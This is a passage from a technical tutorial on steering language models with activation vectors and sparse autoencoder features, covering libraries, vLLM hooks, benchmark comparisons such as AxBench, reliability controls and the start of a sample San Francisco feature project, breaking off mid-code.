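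The steering-vectors library has the safest defaults for computing a first vector, provided the user specifies a single layer. repeng suits people who plan to use their vectors in llama.cpp, and AI Steerability 360 suits those who need to know whether steering works better than the alternatives. EasySteer, which the next section covers, also computes vectors but is built for speed.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

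None of these libraries can tell in advance which layer and strength will work, so the user has to try a grid of them. This is usually called a sweep:

```python
from steering_vectors import train_steering_vector

for layer in (6, 10, 14, 18):
    vec = train_steering_vector(
        model, tokenizer, pairs, layers=[layer])
    for strength in (0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4):
        with vec.apply(model, multiplier=strength):
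            answers = generate(test_prompts)
        print(layer, strength, trait(answers), fluency(answers))
```

`generate`, `trait` and `fluency` are placeholders for functions that the user writes. With 30 test prompts, this produces 600 answers, few enough that the user can read a good sample. A strength of 0 gives the baseline.

The middle of the model is the best place to start. Im and Li tried different layers of their 32-layer model and found that steering improved up to about layer 13 and then got worse. A likely reason is that early layers have not yet computed a representation of the trait from the words of the prompt, so the pairs' activations differ mostly because of wording, while after a late layer few layers remain to turn the change into different behaviour. Im and Li also compared four places within a layer, and the residual stream after the MLP was generally best.

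At a strength of 1, a difference-in-means vector moves the average activation for the negative prompts to the average for the positive prompts, so strengths between 0.5 and 3, the range Im and Li used, are reasonable first guesses. A principal component has length 1 regardless of the size of the trait, so it needs to be scaled to the activations. Published strengths can differ a lot even for the same method and model. IBM's demonstration subtracted 10 times the vector, while Im and Li used at most 3. The length of the vector may explain this, since IBM's toolkit has an option to rescale it to 1.

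Too much strength ruins the text because the steering vector crowds out everything else in the stream. Because normalisation holds the stream's total size roughly constant, a larger share for the vector means a smaller one for the original content. If the two are at right angles, the original content shrinks as follows:

| Length of the added vector, relative to the activation | Original content after normalisation |
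|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 4 | 24% |

The original content includes the grammar of the sentence and what the model has already written. The vector is the same at every token, so as it outweighs that content, the predictions depend less on the context and the model repeats the same few words. Those repetitions become part of the context, which makes further repetition more likely. vgel's honesty vector caused this at a strength of 3, and a creativity or cheerfulness vector would presumably do so too at a high enough strength.

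Repetition also makes fluency harder to measure. A common measure is the probability that the unsteered model assigns to the text, but a phrase becomes very predictable after appearing three or four times, so repetitive text can score well. Counting distinct three-word sequences detects this repetition. A 60-word text that repeats one six-word phrase ten times contains 58 three-word sequences, only 6 of them distinct.

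The trait score needs a similar check, because the Dialz and IBM examples both improved on their target by not doing the task. It helps to ask the judge separately whether the answer does what the prompt requested. Among the settings that pass on fluency and helpfulness, the best choice is usually the lowest strength that gives enough of the trait. The final numbers should come from prompts not used in the sweep, since the best of 20 combinations will look better than it is on the prompts used to select it. A vector that passes on average can still fail on many individual prompts, as the reliability studies in a later section discuss.

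## Steering and reading on fast, multi-GPU inference engines

Most of the libraries so far run on Hugging Face's code, which is easier to hook than an inference engine but much slower at generating text. Most interpretability tools that use an inference engine build on vLLM, a free library for running a model for many requests at once. Its developers credit its speed partly to how it batches requests and to recorded GPU programs, and it can also split a model across several graphics cards. Each of these three features causes a different problem for a plain PyTorch hook.

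### Why an ordinary hook fails

**Batching.** A Hugging Face model usually finishes one batch of prompts before starting the next. vLLM uses continuous batching, which regroups requests at every step. A single pass may process the whole prompt of a new request and compute one more token for each request already under way. vLLM lays all these tokens end to end, so a layer's output has one row per token and no separate axis for prompts. For example, request A arrives with a six-token prompt while B and C are generating text. By the next step, B has finished and D has arrived.

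```
step 1   row        0  1  2  3  4  5  |  6  |  7
         request    A  A  A  A  A  A  |  B  |  C
         req_ids = [A, B, C]     query_start_loc = [0, 6, 7, 8]

step 2   row        0  |  1  |  2  3  4  5
         request    A  |  C  |  D  D  D  D
         req_ids = [A, C, D]     query_start_loc = [0, 1, 2, 6]
```

Request C has moved from row 7 to row 1. To steer only C, a hook has to look up its rows again at every step:

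```python
i = req_ids.index("C")
start, end = query_start_loc[i], query_start_loc[i + 1]
h[start:end] += alpha * v
```

*vLLM-Lens*, the post announcing the tool of the same name, explains that the two lists are part of the information vLLM keeps about each pass. A hook without this lookup would steer every request in the batch. That is harmless if every request should get the same vector, but it ruins a comparison between steered and unsteered answers.

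Starting thousands of small GPU operations from Python takes time, so vLLM records the sequence once as a CUDA graph and replays it. The layers' Python code doesn't run during a replay, so neither do Python hooks. The usual fix is to load the model with `enforce_eager=True`, which turns the graphs off, according to vLLM's documentation. The engine then runs somewhat slower.

In tensor parallelism, every GPU holds a slice of every layer. According to a copy of vLLM's *supported models* page, the engine can split the first matrices of the MLP by column and the last by row. With two GPUs, the column split means each computes half of the inner neurons, so a hook there reads only half the activation. The row split means each GPU produces a full-length vector that is only part of a sum. The GPUs then exchange and add these vectors, which leaves each with the same complete residual stream.

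In the toy model, suppose the MLP's output (−2, 3) is the sum of (−3, 1) from one card and (1, 2) from the other. Steering towards food with a strength of 4 should turn it into (2, 3). If a hook adds (4, 0) on each card before the cards add their vectors, the push is doubled and the result is (6, 3). If the hook runs after the addition, both cards have to apply the vector to keep their copies of the stream the same. Reading is simpler because one copy is enough.

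With prefix caching, vLLM can keep its intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another request starts the same way. A hook then gets no activations for the reused tokens. If the first request was steered, the steering could also affect a later, unsteered request that reuses its results. Unless a tool's documentation says it handles this, it is safer to load the model with `enable_prefix_caching=False`.

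### EasySteer

EasySteer, from Zhejiang University, builds steering into vLLM. It keeps a list of the names that different architectures use for their layers, and wraps every matching layer when the model loads. The wrapper takes the layer's output, applies the steering method and returns the result in the original format. Researchers can add new methods without changing the model code. The tool can also change which experts a mixture-of-experts model selects.

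Each request can have its own vectors, each with a layer, a strength and a trigger. The trigger can limit steering to certain tokens, certain positions, or one of the two stages (reading the prompt and generating text). This example is a shortened version of the one that Xu and colleagues give:

```python
from vllm import LLM, SamplingParams
from vllm.steer_vectors.request import SteerVectorRequest, VectorConfig

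llm = LLM(model="deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B",
          enable_steer_vector=True, enforce_eager=True)
new_paragraph = llm.get_tokenizer().encode(
    "\n\n", add_special_tokens=False)

less_reflection = SteerVectorRequest(
    steer_vector_name="reflection", steer_vector_id=1,
    vector_configs=[VectorConfig(
        path="reflection.gguf", scale=-0.5, target_layers=[20],
        generate_trigger_tokens=new_paragraph, algorithm="direct")])

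answers = llm.generate(
    prompts, SamplingParams(temperature=0, max_tokens=8192),
    steer_vector_request=less_reflection)
```

The second import comes from inside the `vllm` package, so EasySteer needs its own modified copy of the engine. Updates to the official version, which had reached vLLM 0.26.0 by July 2026, arrive only when the EasySteer team merges them. The trigger would also miss some paragraph breaks, because Qwen's tokenizer often merges a full stop and the two line breaks after it into a single token.

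The full example is meant to stop a reasoning model from thinking longer than it needs to. It strengthens a vector for carrying out steps and weakens the vectors for reflecting and for switching approach. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used 40% fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose from 79.6% to 82.3%. The 7-billion-parameter model used only 13% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.5%. Some of the smaller model's accuracy gain may come from the limit of 8,192 tokens, since shorter reasoning is less likely to be cut off before the answer.

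#### Speed

Xu and colleagues measured speed on competition maths problems, using the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on one 48 GB A6000 card. Each tool steered all 28 layers at every token. The steering vectors contained only zeros, so that steering would not change the length of the answers. Speeds are in tokens per second.

| Set-up | One request, up to 2,048 tokens | Batch, up to 128 tokens | Batch, up to 2,048 tokens |
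|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM without steering | 67.8 | 10,248 | 7,563 |
| EasySteer, one vector | 56.8 | 8,991 | 7,074 |
| EasySteer, three vectors | 52.3 | 8,307 | 6,854 |
| pyreft, a library for trained interventions | 27.9 | 1,454 | 653 |
| repeng | 34.7 | 639 | 317 |

The paper's headline speed-up of up to 22.3 times compares EasySteer with repeng in the last column. With one request at a time, EasySteer is only 1.6 times as fast, so most of the advantage comes from batching. The two older libraries worked in fixed batches (64 prompts for repeng and 256 for pyreft), each of which takes as long as its longest answer.

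Steering with one vector slows vLLM by 6% to 12% in batches. But this may not include the slowdown from turning off CUDA graphs, because the baseline probably ran without them too. An A6000 can read 768 GB of memory per second, and the weights take up about 3 GB, so a single request could in principle reach about 250 tokens per second. The baseline reached only 68 tokens per second, as one would expect if Python had to start every operation.

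### A logit lens for models split across cards

*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) uses DeepSpeed, another library that splits a model across cards. Its system handles one prompt at a time, so it doesn't have to find rows in a mixed batch. The paper tests the system on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and on Qwen3 4B, 14B and 32B, using four A6000 cards. The 70B model's weights alone take up 140 GB, or 35 GB per card.

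The system applies the logit lens to every layer. As the model generates each token, wrappers save the outputs of attention, the MLP and the whole layer. After the last token, the system multiplies all the saved vectors by the unembedding matrix at once. For 1,500 tokens, 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per vector, each of the three kinds of output takes up 1.97 GB, or 5.9 GB in total. Saving the scores for all 128,256 vocabulary tokens instead would take 31 GB for each kind. Desai and colleagues claim that the system uses up to seven times less memory than an earlier tool, but they give no measurements to support this.

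To save memory, the system keeps only the few highest-scoring tokens and applies softmax to those alone. This makes the model look more certain than it is. If the top three tokens have true probabilities of 3%, 2% and 1%, the system shows 50%, 33% and 17%.

| Model | Tokens generated | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 500 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 to 500 | 20 to 25 |
| Qwen3 14B | 500 | 20.8 |
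| Qwen3 32B | 500 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 500 to 2,500 | 20 |

The abstract reports speeds of 20 to 100 tokens per second, but no speed in the paper's tables exceeds 29. The abstract also reports a speed-up of up to 41 times, which applies only to Llama 3.1 8B. The baseline for that figure was a reimplementation of LogitLens4LLMs, which reruns the model for every layer and generates 0.6 tokens per second. The paper says in one place that the baseline ran on one GPU and in another that it ran on four.

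The caption of a separate table of average speeds still contains the instruction "Replace dummy values with measured results." The averages are close to the figures above, so the dummy values may have been replaced and the note left in by mistake. Until the paper is corrected, the speeds it reports are best treated as rough indications.

Desai and colleagues computed steering vectors from multiple-choice questions on corrigibility, self-awareness and power-seeking, and applied them at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a line to each prompt's results and reported a mean slope of 0.702. At layer 35, the slopes were 0.72 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.55 for Qwen3 14B and 0.49 for Qwen3 32B. The measure is presumably a difference in logits, so a slope of 0.7 would mean that each added unit of strength doubles the odds of the target answer.

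The steering table also lists results for Llama 3.1 8B at layers 35 and 62. Those two rows must be mislabelled, because that model has only 32 layers, the same number as Llama 3 8B (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026, *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*). The 70B result is more plausible, since layer 35 of 80 is near the middle of the model.

### NNsight on vLLM

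NNsight can also run traces on vLLM. NDIF lists vLLM among the runtimes included in version 0.8.4. Traces look much the same as before, and `invoke` should handle the row lookup.

Code written for Hugging Face models may still need changes to run on vLLM. vLLM's tensors have no separate axis for prompts, so `output[:, -1]` could select the last coordinate of every token's vector instead of the last token. Work that needs gradients should use the Hugging Face runtime, because vLLM only runs models forward and doesn't keep the values a backward pass needs.

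NDIF's page lists no limits for vLLM, so it is less clear which models and multi-card set-ups work. The most detailed account is in *vLLM-Lens*, a paper from the developers of a competing tool, and covers the older NNsight version 0.6.3. *vLLM-Lens* reports that NNsight worked with only one version of vLLM, had only recently gained tensor parallelism, and lacked pipeline parallelism, which places whole layers on different cards. In the paper's multi-server tests, NNsight ran out of memory even with small models. A development version was as fast as the competing tool on one card but took 1.9 times as long on four. Some or all of these limits may be gone in NNsight 0.8.4, so it makes sense to try a one-line trace on the intended model and number of cards before planning a study around it.

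### vLLM-Lens and vLLM Hook

vLLM-Lens comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Alan Cooney developed it. It installs as a plug-in for the ordinary vLLM package. The user adds an option to a request, either `output_residual_stream` to read certain layers or `apply_steering_vectors` to change them. One batch can therefore contain steered requests, requests whose activations the user wants to save, and plain ones. The plug-in steers on every card that shares a layer, but reads from only one.

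*vLLM-lens* works only on the residual stream. On the package page, Cooney recommends editing the source code or switching to NNsight or TransformerLens for anything else. But the tool supports very large models. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes (classifiers that read activations) over 371 dialogues with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 in 4 minutes and 26 seconds, using four servers with four H100 GPUs each.

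IBM's *vLLM Hook*, another plug-in from 2026, can also read attention patterns and individual heads, which vLLM-Lens can't do without changes. vLLM has since added its own way to export activations, but ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* notes that the documented version saves them only for the tokens of the prompt. That version therefore can't be used to study what happens while the model writes its answer. ProjectDMX makes a competing tool, DMI, which records activations for both the prompt and the answer.

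### Which speeds can be compared

No two of the published speed-ups share a model, a task and a baseline, so they can't rank the tools.

| Source | Model and hardware | Task | Baseline | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 1.5B model, one A6000 | Steer all 28 layers | repeng | 22.3 |
| Desai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, four A6000s | Logit lens at every layer | One run per layer | 33 to 42 |
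| *vLLM-Lens* | OPT 30B, one GPU | Save one layer's activations | Hugging Face with hooks | 8.1 |
| *vLLM-Lens* | The same | The same | TransformerLens | 44.8 |

The last two rows do share a set-up, and comparing them suggests that TransformerLens was about 5.5 times slower than plain hooks on this task. vLLM-Lens's developers warn that they tuned it on the same cluster, which may favour it. They also found it about 20% slower than running vLLM without reading activations.

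### When a newcomer needs an engine

A first project rarely needs a fast inference engine. The layer and strength sweep in the previous section produces 600 answers. At 128 tokens each and the speeds that Xu and colleagues measured, generating them takes two minutes with repeng and nine seconds with EasySteer, so installing a second tool would take longer than the time it saves. Generating 10,000 answers of 2,000 tokens takes about 17 hours with repeng and 47 minutes with EasySteer, and at that scale the engine is worth installing.

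The other reason to use an engine is that the model doesn't fit on one card. At two bytes per parameter, an 80 GB card can hold about 30 billion parameters plus working memory. For larger models, the options are NDIF, if it hosts the model and the user qualifies for access, or an engine running on several of the user's own cards. Before using an engine, it helps to run one prompt on a small model through both the engine and ordinary hooks. Comparing the saved activations will reveal a wrong layer, a wrong row or a vector that the cards have added twice.

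## Comparative tests of SAE features and steering vectors

A hook can add the right vector at the right layer and still not change the model's behaviour as the user intended. Comparing saved activations only catches bugs in the tool. To test whether the method works, researchers have to score the model's behaviour and compare the result with that of a simpler method, such as asking for the behaviour in the prompt.

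### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a dozen methods on the residual stream of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at layers 10 and 20 of the 2B model and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model. For each of these four layers, it drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for the Gemma Scope SAEs.

Most of the methods learn from examples, so each concept had 144. GPT-4o-mini wrote half of them as answers that include the concept, and the unsteered Gemma model wrote the other half. Each example cost less than $0.00006, or less than a cent per concept for the full set. The SAEs needed no examples because Neuronpedia's label already linked the concept to a feature.

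The benchmark has two tasks. In the detection task, a method scores about 72 new texts by how strongly the concept is present. Some texts are deliberately hard, so if the concept is river banks, one might mention a savings bank. The measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

In the steering task, the model answers ten everyday instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, used five of the instructions to pick the best one for each concept, and scored the other five. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

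```
score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)
```

The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, and any zero makes the score zero. An unsteered model usually writes a fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept, and an ordinary average would give that answer 1.33.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
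| LoReFT, a trained edit of the activations | | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model and 20 concepts only) | | 0.676 |
| LoRA | | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
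| Word counts | 0.914 | |

For detection, "prompting" means asking a language model whether the text contains the concept.

The lowest score above zero is 1, so the average score also limits the share of answers that could have passed all three ratings. That share lies between 8% and 17% for SAE features, between 12% and 24% for the difference in means, and between 45% and 89% for prompting. The difference in means scored higher than SAE features, but most of its answers also failed at least one rating.

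The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering. It learns whatever direction separates the two sets of texts, and adding that direction to the residual stream doesn't necessarily make the model write about the concept. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, trains one vector for both detection and steering, and it did much better than the other single-vector methods.

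### Probes on features and probes on activations

In concept detection, using the training examples instead of the labels to choose SAE features raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAE was the same in both cases, so the labels caused most of the SAEs' poor result. Wu and colleagues similarly say that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe single tokens and miss concepts that are more abstract.

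The best feature scored slightly below a probe on the raw activations (0.940) and barely above a classifier that counts words (0.914). Word counts do this well partly because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and tends to use obvious vocabulary. A harder test with natural texts might show a clearer difference between the methods, in either direction. But when labelled examples are available, these results give little reason to prefer a feature to a probe or a difference in means, both of which take seconds to compute.

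Google DeepMind has also become more sceptical of SAEs. In 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues there published a progress update whose title mentions negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and a lower priority for SAE research. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites this update.

The best remaining argument for SAEs is that they produce a list of candidate concepts without being told what to look for, while a probe can only find a concept that somebody has already thought of and collected examples for. AxBench doesn't test this ability but in a sense assumes it, because its list of concepts came from the SAEs' own features. Supervised methods then beat the SAEs on those concepts. Wu and colleagues suggest that the two approaches could complement each other. A researcher could find an unexpected concept on Neuronpedia, write examples of it, and train a probe to measure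 it.

An SAE's list of features will have gaps. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that nothing guarantees the list is complete, and they cite a finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. So a concept missing from one SAE may still be present in the model.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Choosing a feature that detected the concept better didn't improve steering (0.157 against 0.165). Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) explain this in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. Input features respond to certain tokens in the text, output features make the model produce certain tokens, and few features do both.

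In one example, a feature at layer 8 fires on the word "primary". Raising it a little had no visible effect, and raising it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A feature at layer 22 makes the model more likely to output "hair" but never fires on that word. Steering with it at the right strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

To find output features, Arad and colleagues give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise one feature by ten times the largest feature value on that prompt. They then look at the 20 tokens that the feature promotes according to the logit lens, and take the one that the model now ranks highest:

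```
P            = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability
output score = P with the feature raised − P without it
```

With a vocabulary as large as Gemma's, the first factor is close to 1 for any token near the top, so the score is roughly the probability the model gives to the feature's best token. Computing it takes one run per feature and no examples. About 60% of the sampled features scored below 0.01. As a control, removing random sets of features of the same size didn't improve steering.

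Most features in the first half of the network were input features. High output scores appeared mainly in the last third, which starts at about layer 17 in Gemma 2 2B. The layer 12 SAE from the earlier examples is therefore probably a poor place to look for a steering feature. In AxBench, however, SAE features for the 2B model steered slightly better at layer 10 than at layer 20.

Arad and colleagues then reran the AxBench steering task on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features above a certain output score.

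| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features in the rerun, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features in the rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement, but part of it did not come from the filter. At layer 31, three quarters of the gain came from just repeating the experiment. Arad and colleagues think a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge may have caused this. They didn't rerun the other methods, which might also have scored higher the second time, so it is unclear whether SAE features overtook ReFT-r1 at that layer.

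The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter. They measure how well the good features steer, but a particular concept that someone wants to steer may not have one. The score suits concepts with typical words, such as hair, but no list of 20 tokens captures a trait like honesty.

Jørgensen and Hansen instead labeled features with the topic tags that Stack Exchange users give their own posts, such as "baseball". They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, looked for features that are often active in posts with a given tag and rarely in others, and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA for several forums, but not as well as prompting. Also using the output score to select features helped only modestly.

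The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also did better on the forum tags than on Neuronpedia's labels, probably because "baseball" is an easier request than many automatic labels, and LoRA might have improved too. The ratings for containing the concept are more convincing. Features and prompts were rated similarly on the forum tags, but features were far behind on Neuronpedia's labels. So some SAE features steer towards what a good label names, but users can't rely on the automatic labels to identify them.

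### Cleaner vectors on the same benchmark

A steering vector can also fail because its training examples differ in more than the concept. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. For ten AxBench concepts, they built one training set with a natural mix of topics and another in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. With the skewed set, a vector computed from the difference between class averages pointed mostly towards the topic (a cosine similarity of 0.85), and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306.

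The method compares the target concept with many other concepts at once. It keeps only the directions along which the target's activations vary more than the other concepts' activations, and projects the vector onto them. With the skewed set, the projected vector retained almost none of the topic (a similarity of 0.07) and scored 0.543.

In the main comparison on Gemma 2 9B, the method scored 0.84 on AxBench, against 0.48 for the ordinary difference in means and 1.03 for a one-sentence prompt. Prompting scored highest on AxBench with all three models in the study, but on Gemma the vector beat the prompt for personality traits, emotions and truthfulness. A more carefully written prompt might have narrowed that lead. The vector also had the advantage of being used at the strength that gave the highest score, while the prompt was not tuned in this way. A blind study with 23 human raters ranked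 the methods in the same order as the judge, so the ranking is unlikely to be due to a quirk of the judge.

These scores aren't comparable with those in the original AxBench table, because Xenos and colleagues used a different judge. But they also scored the unsteered Gemma model, which the original table omits. It got 0.17, because a few answers touch on the concept even without steering. If the unsteered model would have scored about the same in the original test, the SAE features' score of 0.165 there was no improvement over not steering.

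### Vectors that work on some inputs and reverse on others

All the scores so far are averages, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of steering on individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They computed difference-in-means vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat from multiple-choice questions in 40 datasets, most of them about a persona or belief. For each test question, they varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5, measured the target answer's logit minus the other answer's, and fitted a line to this difference as a function of strength. A positive slope means the vector works as intended on that question.

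The slopes varied widely on every dataset. On several, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, so adding the vector made the target answer less likely. The average slope doesn't show this variation. For example, a vector with a slope of 0.8 on all of ten questions has the same average as one with a slope of 2 on six of them and −1 on the other four. But at a strength of 1, the second vector cuts the odds of the target answer on those four questions to about a third of what they were.

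Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was B, others when it was A, and others when it was "Yes" rather than "No". Tan and colleagues had already balanced the letters in the training data, so balancing alone doesn't solve the problem.

They also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Most vectors that worked well on the original prompts still worked, though usually less well, and some failed. The vectors carried over best when the model behaved similarly under both prompts, which is a problem for anyone who wants to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do. The same traits tended to be easy to steer in both models (a rank correlation of 0.77), so if steering fails for a trait, switching to another model is unlikely to help.

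Later work has mostly confirmed the problem and found partial fixes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* traces it to the activations. Steering is more reliable when the differences between the positive and negative activations point in similar directions from pair to pair. Users can therefore check for the problem with little compute before generating any text. If the average cosine similarity between the pairs' differences is low, one vector probably can't represent the trait.

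Another cause is the choice of layer. Nelwan and Wicaksono tested six persona traits on two 8-billion-parameter models and found that the best layers change from one input to the next. On Aya Expanse, using a standard method to choose three fixed layers for each trait made the target answer less likely on average for three of the six traits. They trained a small network to pick layers from the prompt and used a check that stops adding layers when more steering no longer helps. The network recovered 93% of the best possible gain on Llama 3 and 65% on Aya Expanse. With the check, steering never left a trait below its unsteered average. The method needs labelled training questions for each trait and a few short trial runs for each prompt.

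Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, kept the vector d fixed and let the strength depend on the activation:

```
h' = h + (c · [h, 1]) d
```

The second vector, c, sets the steering strength from the current activation, so it can be large at one token and zero or negative at the next. Training c took ten example answers per task. On eleven tasks and four models, with 50 new test prompts each, this method beat steering with a fixed strength in nearly every combination of task and model. It also matched or exceeded LoRA and a form of ReFT trained on the same examples.

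In one control experiment, a random direction used in place of d could also steer the model on several tasks, although usually less well. A meaningless direction can therefore produce the desired behaviour if the steering strength can be varied enough, so successful steering alone doesn't prove that the vector represents the trait.

### Controls for your own experiment

These results suggest five checks, most of which cost little more than the experiment itself. The first is a **random vector of equal length**. Any large addition disturbs the model, and a disturbed model may refuse more often, write shorter answers or change its tone. The length must match because a shorter vector would disturb the model less:

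```python
import torch

def random_like(v, seed):
    g = torch.Generator().manual_seed(seed)
    r = torch.randn(v.shape, generator=g).to(v)
    return r * v.norm() / r.norm()
```

In 2,304 dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to v, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. A single random vector may have an unusual effect by chance, so using several is better. If v were no better than a random direction, it would beat all 19 random vectors only one time in twenty. For an SAE feature, other randomly chosen features are a stricter control, because the SAE learned their directions from real activations too.

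A **prompt-only baseline** shows whether steering is worth the trouble in practice. It should use the same test prompts and the same judge as the steering test. Testers can fairly try several wordings and keep the best, since they also try several strengths for the vector. A vector that does worse than the prompt can still be useful for research. Jørgensen and Hansen regard feature steering as controlled damage that is of little use in a product, but they value it as evidence that a feature's label is correct.

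The effect of a steering vector should be measured on **held-out prompts**, separate from those used to choose its strength. Suppose a vector does nothing and 15% of answers mention the concept anyway. With five prompts per strength and 14 strengths, there is a 92% chance that at least one strength will show the concept in two or more answers out of five, if the strengths' results are independent. Choosing that strength and reporting its rate of at least 40% would present chance as an effect. Some of the held-out prompts should also differ in format from the training pairs, for example by using free text if the pairs were multiple choice, or a different system prompt.

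Tests should report a **fluency score** alongside the trait score for every setting, not just as an overall average. Nelwan and Wicaksono counted 942 answers whose perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to another model, rose by more than 100, and 97% of them came from a single trait on a single model. An average over all traits would have made the method look slightly worse everywhere, hiding that it was unusable for that trait and model but fine in most other settings.

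The last check is the **spread across inputs**. If `steered` and `plain` hold one trait score per held-out prompt, with and without the vector, three numbers are enough for a start:

```python
effect = steered - plain
print(effect.mean(), effect.std(), (effect < 0).float().mean())
```

The third number is the share of prompts on which the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. This share is unreliable when measured on only a few prompts. A vector that reverses on 10% of inputs has a 35% chance of showing no reversals in a test with 10 prompts, and a 4% chance with 30.

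## A first project that combines the tools

A small study of one harmless topic, the city of San Francisco, can use most of these tools together. Neuronpedia labels feature 9435 in the layer 12 SAE of Gemma 2 2B as relating to San Francisco and its surroundings. The study would first test whether the feature tracks the city or only its name. It would then test whether adding the feature's direction makes the model write about San Francisco as often as adding a vector made from contrastive pairs does.

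At two bytes per parameter, the model takes 5.2 GB and the SAE another 0.3 GB, so an 8 GB graphics card is enough. The last step uses a 70-billion-parameter model through NDIF and would run from a laptop.

### Picking three features

The first candidate is feature 9435. The second is 16006, labelled "Descriptions of lively cities", which would be the better explanation if any city turned out to work. You can find the third by searching Neuronpedia with a text that never names the city, such as "Fog covered the Golden Gate Bridge", and choosing a strong feature at "Gate" whose label isn't about grammar or punctuation. The code below uses 164, the Wikipedia feature, as a placeholder so that it runs as printed, but 164 should fail the test.

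The study depends on finding plausible features, so if neither search finds one for a topic, it is better to change the topic than to stretch a label to fit it. Neuronpedia lets users compile dashboards into a list with its own link, which is a convenient way to record the candidates before any results are in.

### Loading the model and checking the layer

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer
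from sae_lens import SAE

torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
name, device = "google/gemma-2-2b", "cuda"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    name, dtype=torch.bfloat16).to(device)
sae_id = "layer_12/width_16k/canonical"
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(
    "gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical", sae_id, device=device)

def hidden(output):
    return output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output

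def read(text, k=12):
    saved = {}
    def hook(module, inputs, output):
        saved["h"] = hidden(output)[0, 1:].float()
    handle = model.model.layers[k].register_forward_hook(hook)
    model(**tok(text, return_tensors="pt").to(device))
    handle.remove()
    return saved["h"]        # (tokens, 2304), without the start marker
```

The local part uses plain PyTorch hooks because they depend on the fewest packages. Before measuring anything, it's worth checking that `read` returns the activations the SAE was trained on. `about` and `others` are the two lists of texts described in the next step.

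```python
for k in (11, 12, 13):
    h = torch.cat([read(t, k) for t in about + others])
    f = sae.encode(h)
    error = (h - sae.decode(f)).norm(dim=-1) / h.norm(dim=-1)
    print(k, (f > 0).sum(-1).float().mean(), error.mean())
```

Layer 12 should have the smallest error of the three, close to 0.4, with about 80 active features per token. These values follow from Neuronpedia's page for this SAE and are based on long web texts, so short sentences will give somewhat different results. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a wrong layer may have only a slightly larger error, and comparing the layers is more informative than any single number. If the smallest error is at layer 11 or 13, there is a mistake to find before continuing.

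### Twenty texts about the city and twenty others

The choice of texts matters more than the code. If all twenty texts about San Francisco name it and all twenty others are about cooking, a feature for the word "San" gets a perfect score. Four groups of about equal length are better:

| Group | Texts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| About the city, named | 10 | San Francisco raised bus fares in July. |
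| About the city, not named | 10 | The ferry to Alcatraz leaves every half hour. |
| Other places with "San" | 10 | San Diego raised bus fares in July. |
| Everything else | 5 on other cities, 5 on no city | Lisbon's red suspension bridge opened in 1966. |

The score of a text is the feature's highest value on any of its tokens:

```python
candidates = [9435, 16006, 164]

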